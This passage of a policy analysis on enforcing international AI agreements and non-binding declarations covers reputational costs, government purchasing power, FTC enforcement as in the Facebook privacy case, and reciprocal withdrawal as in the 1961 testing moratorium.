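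MIRI would have governments threaten sabotage over earlier and more visible steps, such as making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place. An agreement with a chip register and a compute limit would give governments clearer thresholds for such threats. Sabotage would still risk escalation, however, so it is a poor substitute for the milder responses. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making their societies better able to withstand AI-related harm.

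### Penalties for breaking a non-binding declaration

A government cannot sue another for breaking a non-binding declaration, but signatories can still impose costs.

Reputational damage is the easiest penalty to impose, since a government or a journalist can publish evidence of a broken promise within days. It works best on companies, which can lose customers and staff. A powerful government that considers AI vital to its security is likely to accept the embarrassment, much as Russia did after 2014.

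Governments can also use their purchasing power. If a company has pledged to hire an independent auditor, a government can make the audit a condition of its next contract and stop paying if the company does not comply. This makes the pledge enforceable, but only for companies that want the government's business. Officials may also be reluctant to enforce the condition if they would lose access to the best model.

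Governments can sometimes use domestic law to enforce promises that companies made voluntarily. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and obtained an order against the company in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. The same kind of enforcement could work for a specific public claim about AI safety, though probably not for a statement that a company "will aim to" do something. It would not work against a foreign government, and the Facebook case took years.

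Between governments, the most credible penalty for a violation is to stop complying too. A signatory can do this immediately because it has no legal duty to give notice. Four days after the Soviet Union broke the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961, Kennedy ordered American tests to resume, whereas leaving the INF Treaty took six months. The threat deters a government only if that government benefits from the other side's restraint. China might hesitate to break a joint pause on large training runs if it expected American companies to resume theirs the next day and pull further ahead. The threat would be a much weaker deterrent to a government that thought it was about to take the lead.
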